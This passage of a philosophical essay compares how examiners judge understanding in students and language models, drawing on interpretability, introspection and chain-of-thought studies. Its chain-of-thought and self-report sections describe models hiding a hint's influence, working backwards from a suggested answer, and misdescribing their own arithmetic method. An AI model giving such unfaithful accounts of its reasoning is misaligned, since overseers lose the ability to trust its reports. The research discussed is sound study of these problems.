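Suppose the model gives a total probability of 0.48 to "yes", "sure" and similar replies, 0.12 to "no" and its equivalents, and the rest to evasions. Its credence in *p* is 0.48/0.60, or 0.8. A coherent model would then have a credence of 0.2 in not-*p*. The method measures belief only if the model answers sincerely, which the method can't check.

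One objection to the first escape route is that human raters reward what they think is true, which may differ from what is true. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge this and add that cameras capture only how things look. But people's access to the truth has the same limits. Some current training also avoids the problem with raters by having a computer check whether the model has solved a mathematics problem or written a working program.

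Herrmann and Levinstein challenge an earlier step in the objection, arguing that we can't infer from the goal of a training process how the trained system achieves it. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors reproduce, and tracking the truth often helped. A model might likewise track the truth because that helps it predict text. Hofweber and colleagues can answer that a state can be usefully accurate without having truth as its standard. But if the process that shaped a state fixes its standard, the standard for human beliefs would seem to be reproduction. To avoid this conclusion, they need some later source for the human standard, such as upbringing, argument and correction by other people. Post-training and correction by users are possible counterparts for a model.

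The student has probably spent years being rewarded for answers that examiners accept. That is a reason to check whether the student believes what they write about gravity, but a state shaped by those rewards may still be a belief.

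## Examining internal mechanisms

Suppose a student and a language model both get full marks on twenty questions about falling objects. Each could have applied a rule or remembered the answers to similar questions. More questions of the same kind won't show which, but the examiner can write less familiar ones. Researchers can also examine the computation that produced the model's answers, which is the most direct way to tell whether the model used a rule or memory when both would give the right answers.

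This kind of research is called mechanistic interpretability, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey it in *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

### Four conditions for representing something

Researchers often report that they have found a model's internal "representation" of something. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, discuss four conditions that an internal state should meet before we say that it represents, for example, a bridge:

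- It responds to the bridge, however a text describes it.
- It responds specifically to that bridge, and not equally to any bridge or any landmark.
- Changing the state changes what the system says or does about the bridge.
- The system's use of the state explains why it gets things right about the bridge.

The first two conditions concern correlation, which is easy to find. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) recall a puzzle from Jerry Fodor. If a brain state occurs whenever someone sees a dog, but also when they see a horse in bad light, why does it mean "dog" and not "dog or badly lit horse"? We can't answer this from correlation, but we might from what the rest of the system uses the state for. Landau and Keren also describe a 2026 proof that larger models have more chance correlations between their activations and whatever researchers are looking for. Earlier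 work had found that different models represent things in increasingly similar ways, but much of that similarity disappeared when researchers corrected for chance.

The third condition helps to exclude such accidents. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the example of a street map of Toronto. The map carries information about the ink available at the factory where it was printed, but someone who navigates by it does not use that information, so the map represents the streets and not the ink.

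Yetman rejects the fourth condition because someone who holds a map the wrong way round will get lost every time but still has a map. Yetman requires only that the state enable robust behaviour, meaning behaviour that small changes in circumstances don't disrupt, whether or not it succeeds. This seems right about representation. But an examiner wants to know about understanding, and a student who always reads the map upside down doesn't understand how to get across Toronto, so the fourth condition should stay for the examiner's purpose.

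These conditions don't mention neurons or computer chips. Yetman intends the modified version to apply to any organised physical system, including a person or a fish.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The best-known attempt to find a concept inside a commercial model is *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., May 2024), which studied Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet.

They couldn't simply look for a neuron that stood for the bridge. A model seems to store concepts as directions in the space of its activations, and it packs in many more directions than it has neurons, so each neuron takes part in many concepts. To separate them, the researchers trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activations at a middle layer, **x**, as a sum:

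**x** ≈ **b** + *f*₁**d**₁ + *f*₂**d**₂ + …

Each **d** is a direction, called a feature, each *f* is how strongly that feature is active, and **b** is a constant. Training penalised the autoencoder for using many features at once. The largest version had about 34 million features and used fewer than 300 per token on average. The researchers then read the texts that activated a feature most strongly and guessed what it stood for.

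One feature responded most strongly to references to the Golden Gate Bridge. It was also the most active feature, on average, when Claude read the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in languages including Chinese, Russian and Greek. It responded to pictures of the bridge too, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. This is good evidence for the first condition, though the researchers say they had no rigorous way to measure how often the feature fails to respond to the bridge.

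For the second, another Claude model rated how well about a thousand of the feature's activations fitted the label. Strong activations fitted it very well, while some weaker ones were for text about similar bridges and other San Francisco landmarks. A blog post, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, objects that when the feature is active, the text usually has nothing to do with the bridge, so the name gives a false sense of security. Templeton and colleagues reply that the strongest activations have the most influence on what the model does, but this justifies the name only for strong activations.

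To test the third condition, the researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, Claude then said that it was the Golden Gate Bridge and described its orange colour and sweeping cables, instead of replying that it was an AI with no physical form. The feature clearly affects what Claude says about the bridge.

Beckmann and Queloz count this as evidence that Claude exploits the feature, but it does not meet the fourth condition. The experiment pushed the feature far outside its normal range and produced a mistake. A better test would be to turn the feature off and check whether Claude could still name the orange bridge in San Francisco.

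One feature in Claude responds to computer code for functions that add two numbers, including a function that does so only by calling another one. It was among the ten features that contributed most when Claude worked out the result of a program that adds. When researchers forced the feature on for a program that multiplied 1 by 2, Claude answered 3. The feature therefore seems to make the rest of the model add, which would explain Claude's correct answers when a program does add.

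The autoencoders left up to 35% of the variation in the activations unexplained, and 65% of the features in the largest one never became active in a sample of ten million tokens. Barez and colleagues add that autoencoders can produce duplicate features, and can produce different features when training starts from different random numbers. A model may therefore have a concept even if researchers don't find it with an autoencoder.

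### Concepts, facts and principles

Beckmann and Queloz start from the common philosophical view that understanding something means seeing how its parts connect. They describe three tiers of understanding, each connecting more than the one below.

| Tier | What the system connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Different appearances of one thing | "The orange bridge in San Francisco" and a photograph of it |
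| State of the world | Concepts, into facts that may change | Michael Jordan and basketball |
| Principled | Many facts, under one rule | All the sums in an addition table |

The tiers classify mechanisms, so one model can reach the third tier on one task and recite from memory on the next. In the free fall exam, a candidate could have the concept of an orbiting station and know that astronauts float in it without having the principle that explains both the floating and the tower case.

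The clearest example of the third tier is a tiny network that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained to do modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. The network worked with 113 numbers, from 0 to 112, so 55 + 71 = 13. They trained it on some of the sums and their answers, without giving it the rule.

The model soon got every training sum right and most others wrong, as we would expect if it had memorised the training answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training set, its accuracy on sums it had never seen rose sharply to nearly 100%. Researchers call this sudden improvement "grokking".

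Nanda and colleagues worked out what the network had learned. It turns each number *a* into an angle, 2π*ka*/113, and adds the angles of the two numbers using formulas from school trigonometry, such as

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

The network then gives every possible answer *c* the score cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113). The right answer scores 1, the highest possible. The network doesn't have to subtract 113, because 126 steps around the loop end at the same place as 13.

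One circle isn't precise enough. If *k* = 1, the right answer scores 1, but an answer that is wrong by 1 scores 0.998. If *k* = 20, for example, the answer that is wrong by 1 scores only 0.44, but an answer that is wrong by 17 scores 0.998. Adding the scores from both circles gives 2 for the right answer, 1.44 for the answer that is wrong by 1, and 1.58 for the answer that is wrong by 17. The actual network combined five circles.

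The network learned this rule only when training also penalised large weights, which discouraged it from storing thousands of separate sums. To follow the change, the researchers disabled parts of the network at different points in training. Disabling the rule showed how well the network performed from memory alone, and disabling everything else showed how well it performed with the rule alone. The rule had formed gradually while scores on new sums were still poor. Those scores jumped when the memorised answers faded and stopped interfering.

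Partway through training, the network contained a general method for modular addition but would still have failed a test. On a model-based account, it already had some understanding, while on an ability-based account it had little until its scores improved.

The network only adds numbers modulo 113, whereas a student who understood modular arithmetic could also add modulo 12. The example is good evidence against the claim that networks trained to predict answers can only memorise, but it doesn't show how often large models learn such rules.

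### A board the model never saw

In Othello, a player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. One move can change many squares, so a list of past moves doesn't directly show who holds which square. In 2023, Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves such as "E3, D3, C5", without showing it the board or the rules.

At its best, the model chose a legal move 99.99% of the time. The researchers then trained it again without any games that began with one particular opening move, which removed a quarter of the possible games. When tested on the full range of games, it still chose a legal move 99.98% of the time. Yetman points out that a table of remembered games would have had no entries for the missing quarter.

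Li and colleagues next looked for a representation of the board inside the model, using probes like those other researchers have used to look for representations of truth. Simple probes couldn't tell which squares held black discs and which held white. Nanda and colleagues found that simple probes could identify which discs belonged to the player about to move. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that these probes are over 99% accurate from the end of the fourth layer onwards.

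Then the researchers changed the model's record of the board, for instance by turning a black disc white. The model chose moves that were legal on the altered board and illegal on the real one. Goldstein and Levinstein take this as evidence that the record has the causal powers Fodor required of a representation. The experiment also meets the fourth condition better than the Golden Gate experiment does, because the altered record led to moves that would have been correct if the real board had changed.

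These experiments show less than the phrase "world model" suggests. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) argues that they show a model using a board representation it acquired in training, not a model that could work out the rules of a different game. Even in Othello, the model seemed to rely less on this representation near the end of a game, perhaps because shortcuts were good enough by then.

### Routes through an impossible Manhattan

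A system can also do very well without an accurate picture of its surroundings. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe a version of Connect 4 with seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, in which play continues until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

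Researchers trained models on taxi routes through Manhattan. Each route consisted of a start, a destination and a series of turns. Some models learned from shortest routes and one from random routes. Nearly all the turns the models predicted were legal, and 97% of the routes that the shortest-route model produced were the shortest possible.

Vafa and colleagues then tested whether a model treated two routes to the same corner as leading to the same place. A model that does should allow exactly the same turns after either route. The shortest-route model scored 0.10 on this test, where 1 is perfect, and the model trained on random routes scored 0.50. The researchers drew the map implied by the second model's routes and found streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. They also added random errors to correct routes, at the model's own error rate, and got a map much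 closer to Manhattan, so occasional slips didn't explain the first map's flaws.

Finally, the researchers replaced some of the models' turns with random legal ones, as if a closed road had forced a detour. The table gives the share of routes that remained valid.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns replaced | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
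| Random | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The shortest-route model evidently didn't know its way around the city. The case against the other model was always weaker, since it coped with most detours even though the map drawn from its routes was bizarre. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) reports that this model does contain a highly faithful internal map of Manhattan. The map drawn from its routes couldn't show whether the internal map was wrong or whether the model was bad at tracking its position on a good map.

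That correction weakens the claim that the spaghetti-like map proves a model has no picture of the world, but it doesn't make the model's routes any better. A driver with a perfect map who keeps losing her place on it will still take wrong turns, so finding an accurate representation isn't enough to establish understanding.

Some of the original failures may also reflect how the researchers trained the models, which made only one pass through the routes. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that performance generally hadn't levelled off by that point, and that deeper networks did substantially better. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026), a different training method helped a model handle detours better.

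Vafa and colleagues found that an Othello model trained on championship games usually failed to recognise when two openings led to the same board, while one trained on computer-generated games did well. But the championship collection is far smaller, with 132,588 games compared with almost 24 million generated ones, according to *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025).

### Maps and neurons in people

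People's knowledge of places is also inconsistent. In 1978, the psychologists Albert Stevens and Patty Coupe asked people which way Reno lies from San Diego. They tended to say north-east, but Reno is to the north-west. It is in Nevada, which people know is east of California.

In *Wormholes in Virtual Space* (2017), William Warren and colleagues had people walk through a virtual maze with two hidden "wormholes", which moved them to another part of the maze and rotated them. When people later took shortcuts between objects, the directions they chose didn't fit any flat map, and a map drawn from their choices would have had rips and folds.

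We don't conclude that people with inconsistent mental maps have no idea where anything is, so an inconsistent map can't disqualify a taxi model either. Failing at detours does count against a model, because we would say that a person who got lost almost every time a road was closed didn't know the city, however well they recited the usual routes. To compare people and models properly, researchers could ask taxi drivers for turn-by-turn directions, close some streets, and draw the map that the drivers' answers imply.

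Neuroscientists have found something like the Golden Gate feature in people. In 2005, Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported recordings from epilepsy patients whose doctors had implanted electrodes in their brains to locate the source of their seizures. One neuron responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, to a drawing of her and to her written name. Recordings from another patient showed a similar response to the Sydney Opera House.

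These results satisfy the first condition well. The second is harder to assess, because the researchers could show each patient only about a hundred pictures. They found a neuron that responded to Jennifer Aniston, but the next day, recordings from the same spot also picked up responses to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*. Recording from a neuron also can't show whether its activity causes anything. In 2012, Josef Parvizi and colleagues passed a current through a face-sensitive area of a patient's brain, and the patient saw his doctor's face change shape. That is causal evidence about seeing faces in general, but not about representing one particular person.

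The published evidence that Claude 3 Sonnet represents the Golden Gate Bridge meets the four conditions more completely than the evidence that this neuron represents Halle Berry. Nobody doubts that the patient knew who Berry was, since patients can tell the researchers.

### Mechanistic chauvinism

Millière and Rathkopf call it "mechanistic chauvinism" to assume that a model isn't really competent because it solves a problem differently from a person. They give the example of a model that adds correctly with a general method that people don't use. This method would count as competence because it works for any sum, whereas a giant table of sums would fail on any sum it didn't contain.

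Real models are messier than this example. Beckmann and Queloz report that Claude 3.5 uses several mechanisms at once to add 36 and 59. One estimates that the answer is around 92, another computes that it must end in 95, and a third that its last digit is 5. Together they give 95. Beckmann and Queloz describe models as a "motley mix" of such mechanisms, some general and others little more than memorised text.

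People also use a mixture of methods for arithmetic. The psychologist Robert Siegler showed in the 1980s that the same child will remember the answer to one sum, count up to find another, and break a third into easier parts. Adults check sums in ways that resemble Claude's. They reject 3 + 4 = 12 faster than 3 + 4 = 8, which suggests they use a rough estimate. They also reject a wrong answer faster if it is odd when it should be even. If using several rough methods at once showed that a model couldn't really add, it would show the same about most people.

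A patchwork of mechanisms can fail where a single rule wouldn't, because a poor mechanism may overrule a good one. Beckmann and Queloz raise this objection, which is stronger than the objection that a patchwork is strange. In some models, researchers found a circuit that correctly determined whether a conclusion followed from its premises, but other mechanisms responded to whether the statements sounded plausible and sometimes overrode it. The models were more likely to accept a valid argument about apples being fruits than an equally valid one about apples being institutions.

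People also let the believability of a conclusion affect whether they judge an argument valid. Students tested by Jonathan Evans and colleagues in 1983 accepted 89% of valid arguments with believable conclusions and 56% of those with unbelievable ones. Beckmann and Queloz accept that people use shortcuts, but argue that people can also notice and override them, and that people are driven to look for a few principles that explain many cases. They think models lack this drive, and that good behaviour is therefore less reliable evidence of understanding in a model than in a person.

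If true, this would be a legitimate difference because it concerns what the candidates can do, but it is a matter of degree. Many of the students didn't override their shortcuts even in an experiment about logic, and models that write out their reasoning can sometimes catch their own mistakes. An examiner can test this by giving both candidates arguments with absurd conclusions, with and without time to check their answers.

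Researchers have also begun to separate memorisation from reasoning within models. Beckmann and Queloz describe a 2025 study in which Merullo and colleagues identified weights that mattered for only a few inputs. Removing them made a model worse at reciting text and answering factual questions from memory, but largely preserved its logical reasoning. If the model can still do a particular task without those weights, its success on that task doesn't depend on recitation, even though it has memorised a great deal.

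### What a mechanism should count for

We credit the student with understanding free fall without examining the student's brain. If we don't require inspection for people, we can't require it only for models. A model that does well on a wide range of new questions should therefore get credit even if nobody knows how it works. Anyone who thinks understanding partly consists of having a particular internal structure can still object, but has to require that structure of students too.

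Once someone has found the mechanism that produces the answers, an examiner should take it into account. If a student turned out to be reading answers from a hidden phone, the marks would no longer be evidence of understanding. Finding a table of stored answers inside a model should rule out its marks as evidence for the same reason.

Finding a lookup table is evidence against understanding only for the answers the table explains. Most adults have a mental lookup table that includes 7 × 8 = 56. Yetman notes that a table of products up to 12 × 12 can't give 13 × 12. A child who can work that out by adding 12 to 144 understands something about multiplication, however many other products the child has memorised. The examiner should therefore find out which answers the table covers and test with questions outside it.

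A sceptic may say that models use a looser kind of table, which groups similar inputs together. A translation program using such a table could match "kitty" to "kitten", because they share most of their letter pairs, and produce the French *chaton*. Yetman replies that the groups are themselves representations of what the inputs have in common. That seems right, but it doesn't settle how much the program understands. A program that groups words by their letters would soon mistranslate words that look alike but mean different things.

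Finding a good mechanism should usually change the verdict more than failing to find one. In the earlier illustration, the probability that the model understood was 66% after its first pass. Suppose researchers would find a general rule, meeting all four conditions, in 60% of models that understand free fall and would wrongly report one in 5% of those that don't. If they find one, the likelihood ratio is 12 and the probability rises to about 96%. If they don't, the ratio is 0.40/0.95, or about 0.42, and the probability falls only to 44%. These numbers are hypothetical, but current methods do miss many mechanisms.

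An examiner can also use internal findings to decide what to ask next. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) describes models that predict the paths of planets accurately, but researchers who probed them found that they had not learned Newton's laws. Testing their predictions for familiar planets would not have revealed this. The examiner can then ask how a planet would move if its star had twice the mass, and put the same question to a physics student.

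## Weighing what people and models say about their own thinking

Looking inside a candidate takes special equipment, but any examiner can ask "How did you get that?" The examiner may want a justification, such as why astronauts on the tower would stand on its floor, and can mark it like any other physics answer. Or the examiner may want to know how the candidate actually reached the answer. The reply is then a claim about the candidate's own thinking, which can be false even if the physics is correct.

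As we saw, Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude adds 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the sum with a separate calculation of its last digit. When researchers asked how it had got 95, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. That method is a good justification for the answer, but Claude hadn't used it. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain sums from people's written explanations but had to develop its own way of doing them.

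Claude can give a false account of how it adds numbers. If that showed that Claude doesn't understand addition, the same rule would have to apply to people, because psychologists have tested people's accounts of their own thinking for decades and found some of them false.

### Stockings, detergent and a job applicant

*Verbal Reports on Mental Processes* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which 52 passers-by were asked which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when interviewers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

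In another experiment, students memorised pairs of words and later had to name a detergent, among other things. Learning "ocean–moon" made them more likely to say "Tide". Eight such cues doubled the frequency of the expected answers, from 10% to 20%. The students remembered the word pairs but almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

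Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people in these experiments were judging what would plausibly cause such a choice, rather than observing their own thinking, and that an outsider could judge this equally well. To test this, Nisbett and a colleague had women read a job applicant's file and judge her in four ways. Different readers saw different versions of the file. In some, for example, the applicant was attractive or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers then said how much each detail had influenced them. Outsiders who hadn't seen the file guessed how such details would influence someone.

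| Judgement of the applicant | Correlation of readers' reports with actual effects | Correlation of readers' reports with outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How much they liked her | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The readers were right about what had influenced their judgements of intelligence, but the outsiders were just as accurate. On the other three judgements, both groups were about equally wrong.

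These results have limits, and Nisbett and Wilson mention several. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. The results also describe groups, so a particular shopper who took the pair on the right and said its position made no difference may have been correct about herself.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a different objection, arguing that position was a cause of the shoppers' decision-making but not part of it. A shopper could therefore have known exactly how she decided without knowing what had influenced her. This may be a sound defense of introspection, but it doesn't help an examiner who wants to know why a candidate gave an answer.

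### Defending a choice you didn't make

*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes a way to catch people giving false reasons. An experimenter showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. Three times with each person, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

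People noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and at most 26% when suspicions they mentioned afterwards are included. They explained the choices they hadn't made as confidently, and in as much detail, as the ones they had. Some praised features that only the face they hadn't chosen had. Others gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as a smile when the woman in the photograph looked solemn, so their accounts weren't always inventions. Johansson and colleagues call the effect choice blindness.

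In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tried something similar on people and language models. Fifty people compared pairs of AI-written replies. When they were asked for their reasons, some pages showed the reply they had rejected instead of the one they had chosen. The participants detected 9% of the 200 swaps. Fifteen models made similar comparisons, and Wu then calmly told them that they had preferred the other reply. Nine of the models went along with this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six did so between 4% and 33% of the time.

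The models did much better than the people, but they could still see both replies and their own earlier answer. A person with the same notes would probably notice the false claim too. When Wu had the models give only a letter as their first answer, without reasons, DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false claim 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%. Six models still caught nearly every false claim, so only some models had been relying on their written reasons. Neither result shows that a model remembers making its choice other than by rereading the conversation.

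### When people do know how they chose

Many psychologists long concluded from such experiments that people know little about why they choose as they do. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) found that people can know a good deal. Participants made 100 choices between homes to rent, which differed in nine ways, such as size and kitchen quality. They then reported how much weight they had given to each. The researchers worked out the actual weights from the choices and compared them with the reported ones.

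The average correlation was 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in another, and 0.57 for choices between real films. The researchers described the homes task to 147 decision scientists, whose predictions averaged 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80 or higher. About half of the participants in the homes studies relied on a single feature, which is easy to report, but excluding these participants lowered the averages only to 0.75 and 0.82.

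Morris and colleagues also paid outsiders to work out the weights from a participant's choices. The outsiders' average correlations were about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, well below the participants' own. The readers of the job applicant's file had no such advantage over outsiders.

The two sets of findings are compatible. The researchers had told participants in the homes studies to pay attention to how they were choosing, and the features were all obvious reasons for wanting a home, whereas position on a table is not an obvious reason for liking stockings. People may describe their own choices less accurately outside such conditions. In *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, a study of how parents choose schools, the average correlation between what parents called important and what their choices revealed was only 0.39.

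### A report has to come from what it reports

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose a condition that can be applied to both humans and models. A self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism that helped cause the report. A lucky guess or a plausible story borrowed from other people fails this condition.

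Comșa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini to write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The description included reading the poem aloud several times, which Gemini couldn't have done. Some other parts of the description might loosely fit what happened inside the model, but Comșa and Shanahan think Gemini was most probably imitating how human writers describe their work.

Their other example concerns temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks each word. An older Gemini model running at a low temperature estimated that its temperature was low, because its answers had been consistent and unsurprising. Comșa and Shanahan count this as a minimal case of introspection, since the temperature affected the text and the text affected the estimate. But anyone could have made the same estimate by reading the same text. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*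 (2026) rules out this route with a stricter test, which changes a model's activations but not the visible text.

People's reports don't all meet the condition either. The shoppers' denials fail because they were inaccurate, at least for the group. The readers' reports about the applicant's intelligence were accurate, but outsiders who hadn't judged anyone gave matching reports, so the readers' own thinking needn't have caused theirs. The report that mentioned the smile on the missing photograph does meet the condition, and the reports of most people who chose between homes probably do too. An examiner who accepts "I worked it out from first principles" from a student assumes that the student's report meets the condition, usually without checking.

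### Whether models know themselves better than others do

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, looked for the kind of advantage that people had in the homes studies. They asked 21 models which sentences were grammatical and compared the answers with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. If a model can consult its own knowledge of grammar, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match the probabilities of a very similar model, such as one that differs only in the random numbers it started training with.

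The more alike two models were, the better one's answers predicted the other's probabilities, and a model had no extra advantage in predicting its own. This test is more demanding than the homes studies, where the outsiders were strangers. Nobody has checked whether people would do better than an identical twin who had grown up hearing the same sentences.

Other studies have found that models have an advantage in predicting their own behaviour. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so more accurately than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. Song and colleagues object that the second model may have done worse simply because it was a different model. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that frontier models do have privileged access to how they will behave, though how well they use it varies by task.

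Researchers have also planted a concept in a model's activations and tested whether the model notices it. Wu cites a success rate of only 20% for the best models in one such study. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) adds that a model can often pass such tests by detecting that something is unusual, without identifying the concept.

*Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy, Morris and colleagues, 2025) is the closest match to the human work. The researchers trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it on the choices of 100 imaginary people, each with five random preferences. One, called Macbeth, was shopping for a condo and might care a lot about ceiling height and dislike natural light. The training data included the choices but never how much each feature mattered to each person. In separate conversations, the researchers asked each model to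 imagine being Macbeth and report how heavily it was weighing each feature.

The weights the models reported correlated with the weights they used at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for the smaller model. Training on examples of accurate reports raised these correlations to 0.74 and 0.75. The original models, which hadn't learned the preferences, produced correlations of 0.10 and about zero, so common sense doesn't explain the result. Unlike the people in the homes studies, the models couldn't have inferred the weights by looking back at their choices.

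These figures overlap with the human ones, but the researchers calculated them differently, and people received no training in reporting. Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected. Training a model to make Macbeth's choices may also have taught it to describe his tastes independently of how it makes those choices. Researchers could help settle this by changing the weights inside the model and checking whether its reports change too.

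### Written reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. It resembles the working in an exam, which earns marks because it shows how the candidate reached the answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that a chain of thought often doesn't show how the model reached its answer. Their conditions for faithful reasoning include that the answer depends on the written steps and that the steps leave out nothing important.

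A common test adds a hint to the question, such as "the answer is C". If a model switches to C, the hint presumably influenced it, and a faithful account of its reasoning should include that influence. Barez and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In another case, Claude needed a cosine that it couldn't calculate, and the prompt suggested a final answer of 4. Researchers tracing its computation found that it had worked backwards from the 4 to choose a value for the cosine. Students also work backwards when they have seen the answer at the back of the textbook.

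The students who said "Tide" also left out the hint. When the experimenters asked them directly about the word pairs, about a third said that the pairs had probably influenced them. For some words, though, far more students reported an influence than the cue could have affected. The one-third figure is therefore not a rate of honest admission that can be compared with the models' 25% and 39%. Barez and colleagues also cite a warning that hint tests can exaggerate unfaithfulness, but unfaithful reasoning also occurs without hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes models that reason their way to "yes" both when asked whether X is greater than Y and when asked whether Y is greater than X.

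However, a model can use written reasoning to work through a problem as well as to report its thinking. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that this reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to solve the problem. On easier questions, a model may keep writing even though it has already reached an answer. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) likewise says that models depend more on their written steps when a problem takes more computation, and that this dependence is stronger in models trained specifically to reason. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes these models as more faithful than others, though far from perfect.

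An examiner can test whether a model is using its written working by changing a number halfway through and asking the model to continue. If the answer changes accordingly, the model was using that step. If the answer stays the same, the model may have detected the error or may never have needed the step. The examiner could also hand a student's working back with one number secretly changed. Experiments on choice blindness suggest that the student might not notice.

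### Saying "I don't know"

"I don't know" is also a self-report, and examiners can check it. The testing firm Artificial Analysis takes the questions a model didn't answer correctly and measures how often it guessed instead of declining. Some models guess on more than half of these questions, and others on far fewer. Because this rate excludes questions answered correctly, a model that answers 70% of questions correctly and guesses on 60% of the rest gives a wrong answer to 18% of all questions.

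People are overconfident too. In experiments published in 1977, Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues asked people questions such as which of two causes of death was more common, and had them state the odds that they were right. When people gave odds of 1,000 to 1, they were wrong more than one time in ten. These results can't be compared directly with the models' results, because the people had to choose an answer and the models could decline. To compare them, researchers would have to give people and models the same questions, the same option to decline and the same penalty for a wrong answer. The penalty matters because guessing is sensible when a wrong answer isn't penalized.

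The large differences between models suggest that guessing depends heavily on how developers train them. Anthropic found part of the mechanism in one version of Claude. By default, a circuit makes the model reply that it lacks the information to answer. When the model recognises a name, such as Michael Jordan, another feature switches that circuit off. The model declined to answer a question about the unknown Michael Batkin, but when researchers activated the "known answer" feature, it answered that he played chess. Claude can also make up an answer without this intervention when it recognises a name but has no other information about the person.

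In this case, Claude's "I don't know" comes close to meeting Comșa and Shanahan's condition. Claude has an internal state that usually tracks whether it knows the answer. That state causes the report, and changing the state changes the report. The evidence for this is better than for most of what models say about themselves.

### "Humans are unreliable reporters too"

People who defend describing models as reasoning or understanding often say that humans can't reliably report their own thinking either, so it is unfair to demand that machines do. In *The “humans are imperfect reporters too” defense*, a May 2026 post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, Jessica Hullman calls this bad logic. She objects that it treats two kinds of report as indistinguishable because they look alike and are both imperfect, with no good reason to think that similar processes produce them.

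Shared unreliability doesn't show that people and models produce accounts of their own thinking in similar ways. Two witnesses can both be wrong about a robbery, one because it was dark and the other because he wasn't there. Claude's account of carrying the 1 and a shopper's account of why she chose her stockings may both be plausible stories borrowed from other people, but we would need evidence about how each account arose to conclude that.

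The defence does succeed against the narrower claim that a false self-report shows a lack of understanding. The shoppers knew what stockings were, and a chess master who misremembers how she found a move still understands chess. Suppose that 50% of systems that understand addition would misdescribe their method, as would 60% of those that don't. A false description then has a likelihood ratio of 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83, and would lower a 66% probability of understanding only to about 62%. These numbers are invented, but anyone who treats a false description as decisive has to explain why the real ratio is much lower, and why it would be lower for models than for people.

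Hullman also argues that words like "reasoning" and "understanding" get their meaning from experience. We notice in ourselves the difference between really thinking and going through the motions, and we assume that other people do too. This may well be how we got the words, but it doesn't follow that they apply only to beings with such experiences. People first knew heat by how it felt, yet a furnace can be hot without anyone touching it. The sense of having really thought about something is also a self-report, and the people defending the wrong photograph sounded just as sure as when they defended the right one.

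In the free fall exam, either candidate should earn marks for saying "the tower holds the station up", especially if the candidate can also say what would happen if the tower collapsed. Neither should earn marks for saying "I pictured myself standing on the tower", because the examiner can't check it and a candidate could say it without understanding why the astronauts don't float.

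## Deciding whether lack of a body counts against understanding

The student in the free fall exam has jumped off walls, dropped plates and stood in a lift as it started to go down, while the model has never fallen or felt heavy. Many people think this difference justifies different verdicts on the same answers, which makes their view an asymmetry argument.

People who say that a model can't understand because it has no body may be making any of three claims:

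- A body is part of what understanding is (the constitutive claim).
- A system has to acquire understanding through bodily experience, though it might keep the understanding if it later lost the body (the learning claim).
- A system without a body will tend to get particular things wrong (the gap claim).

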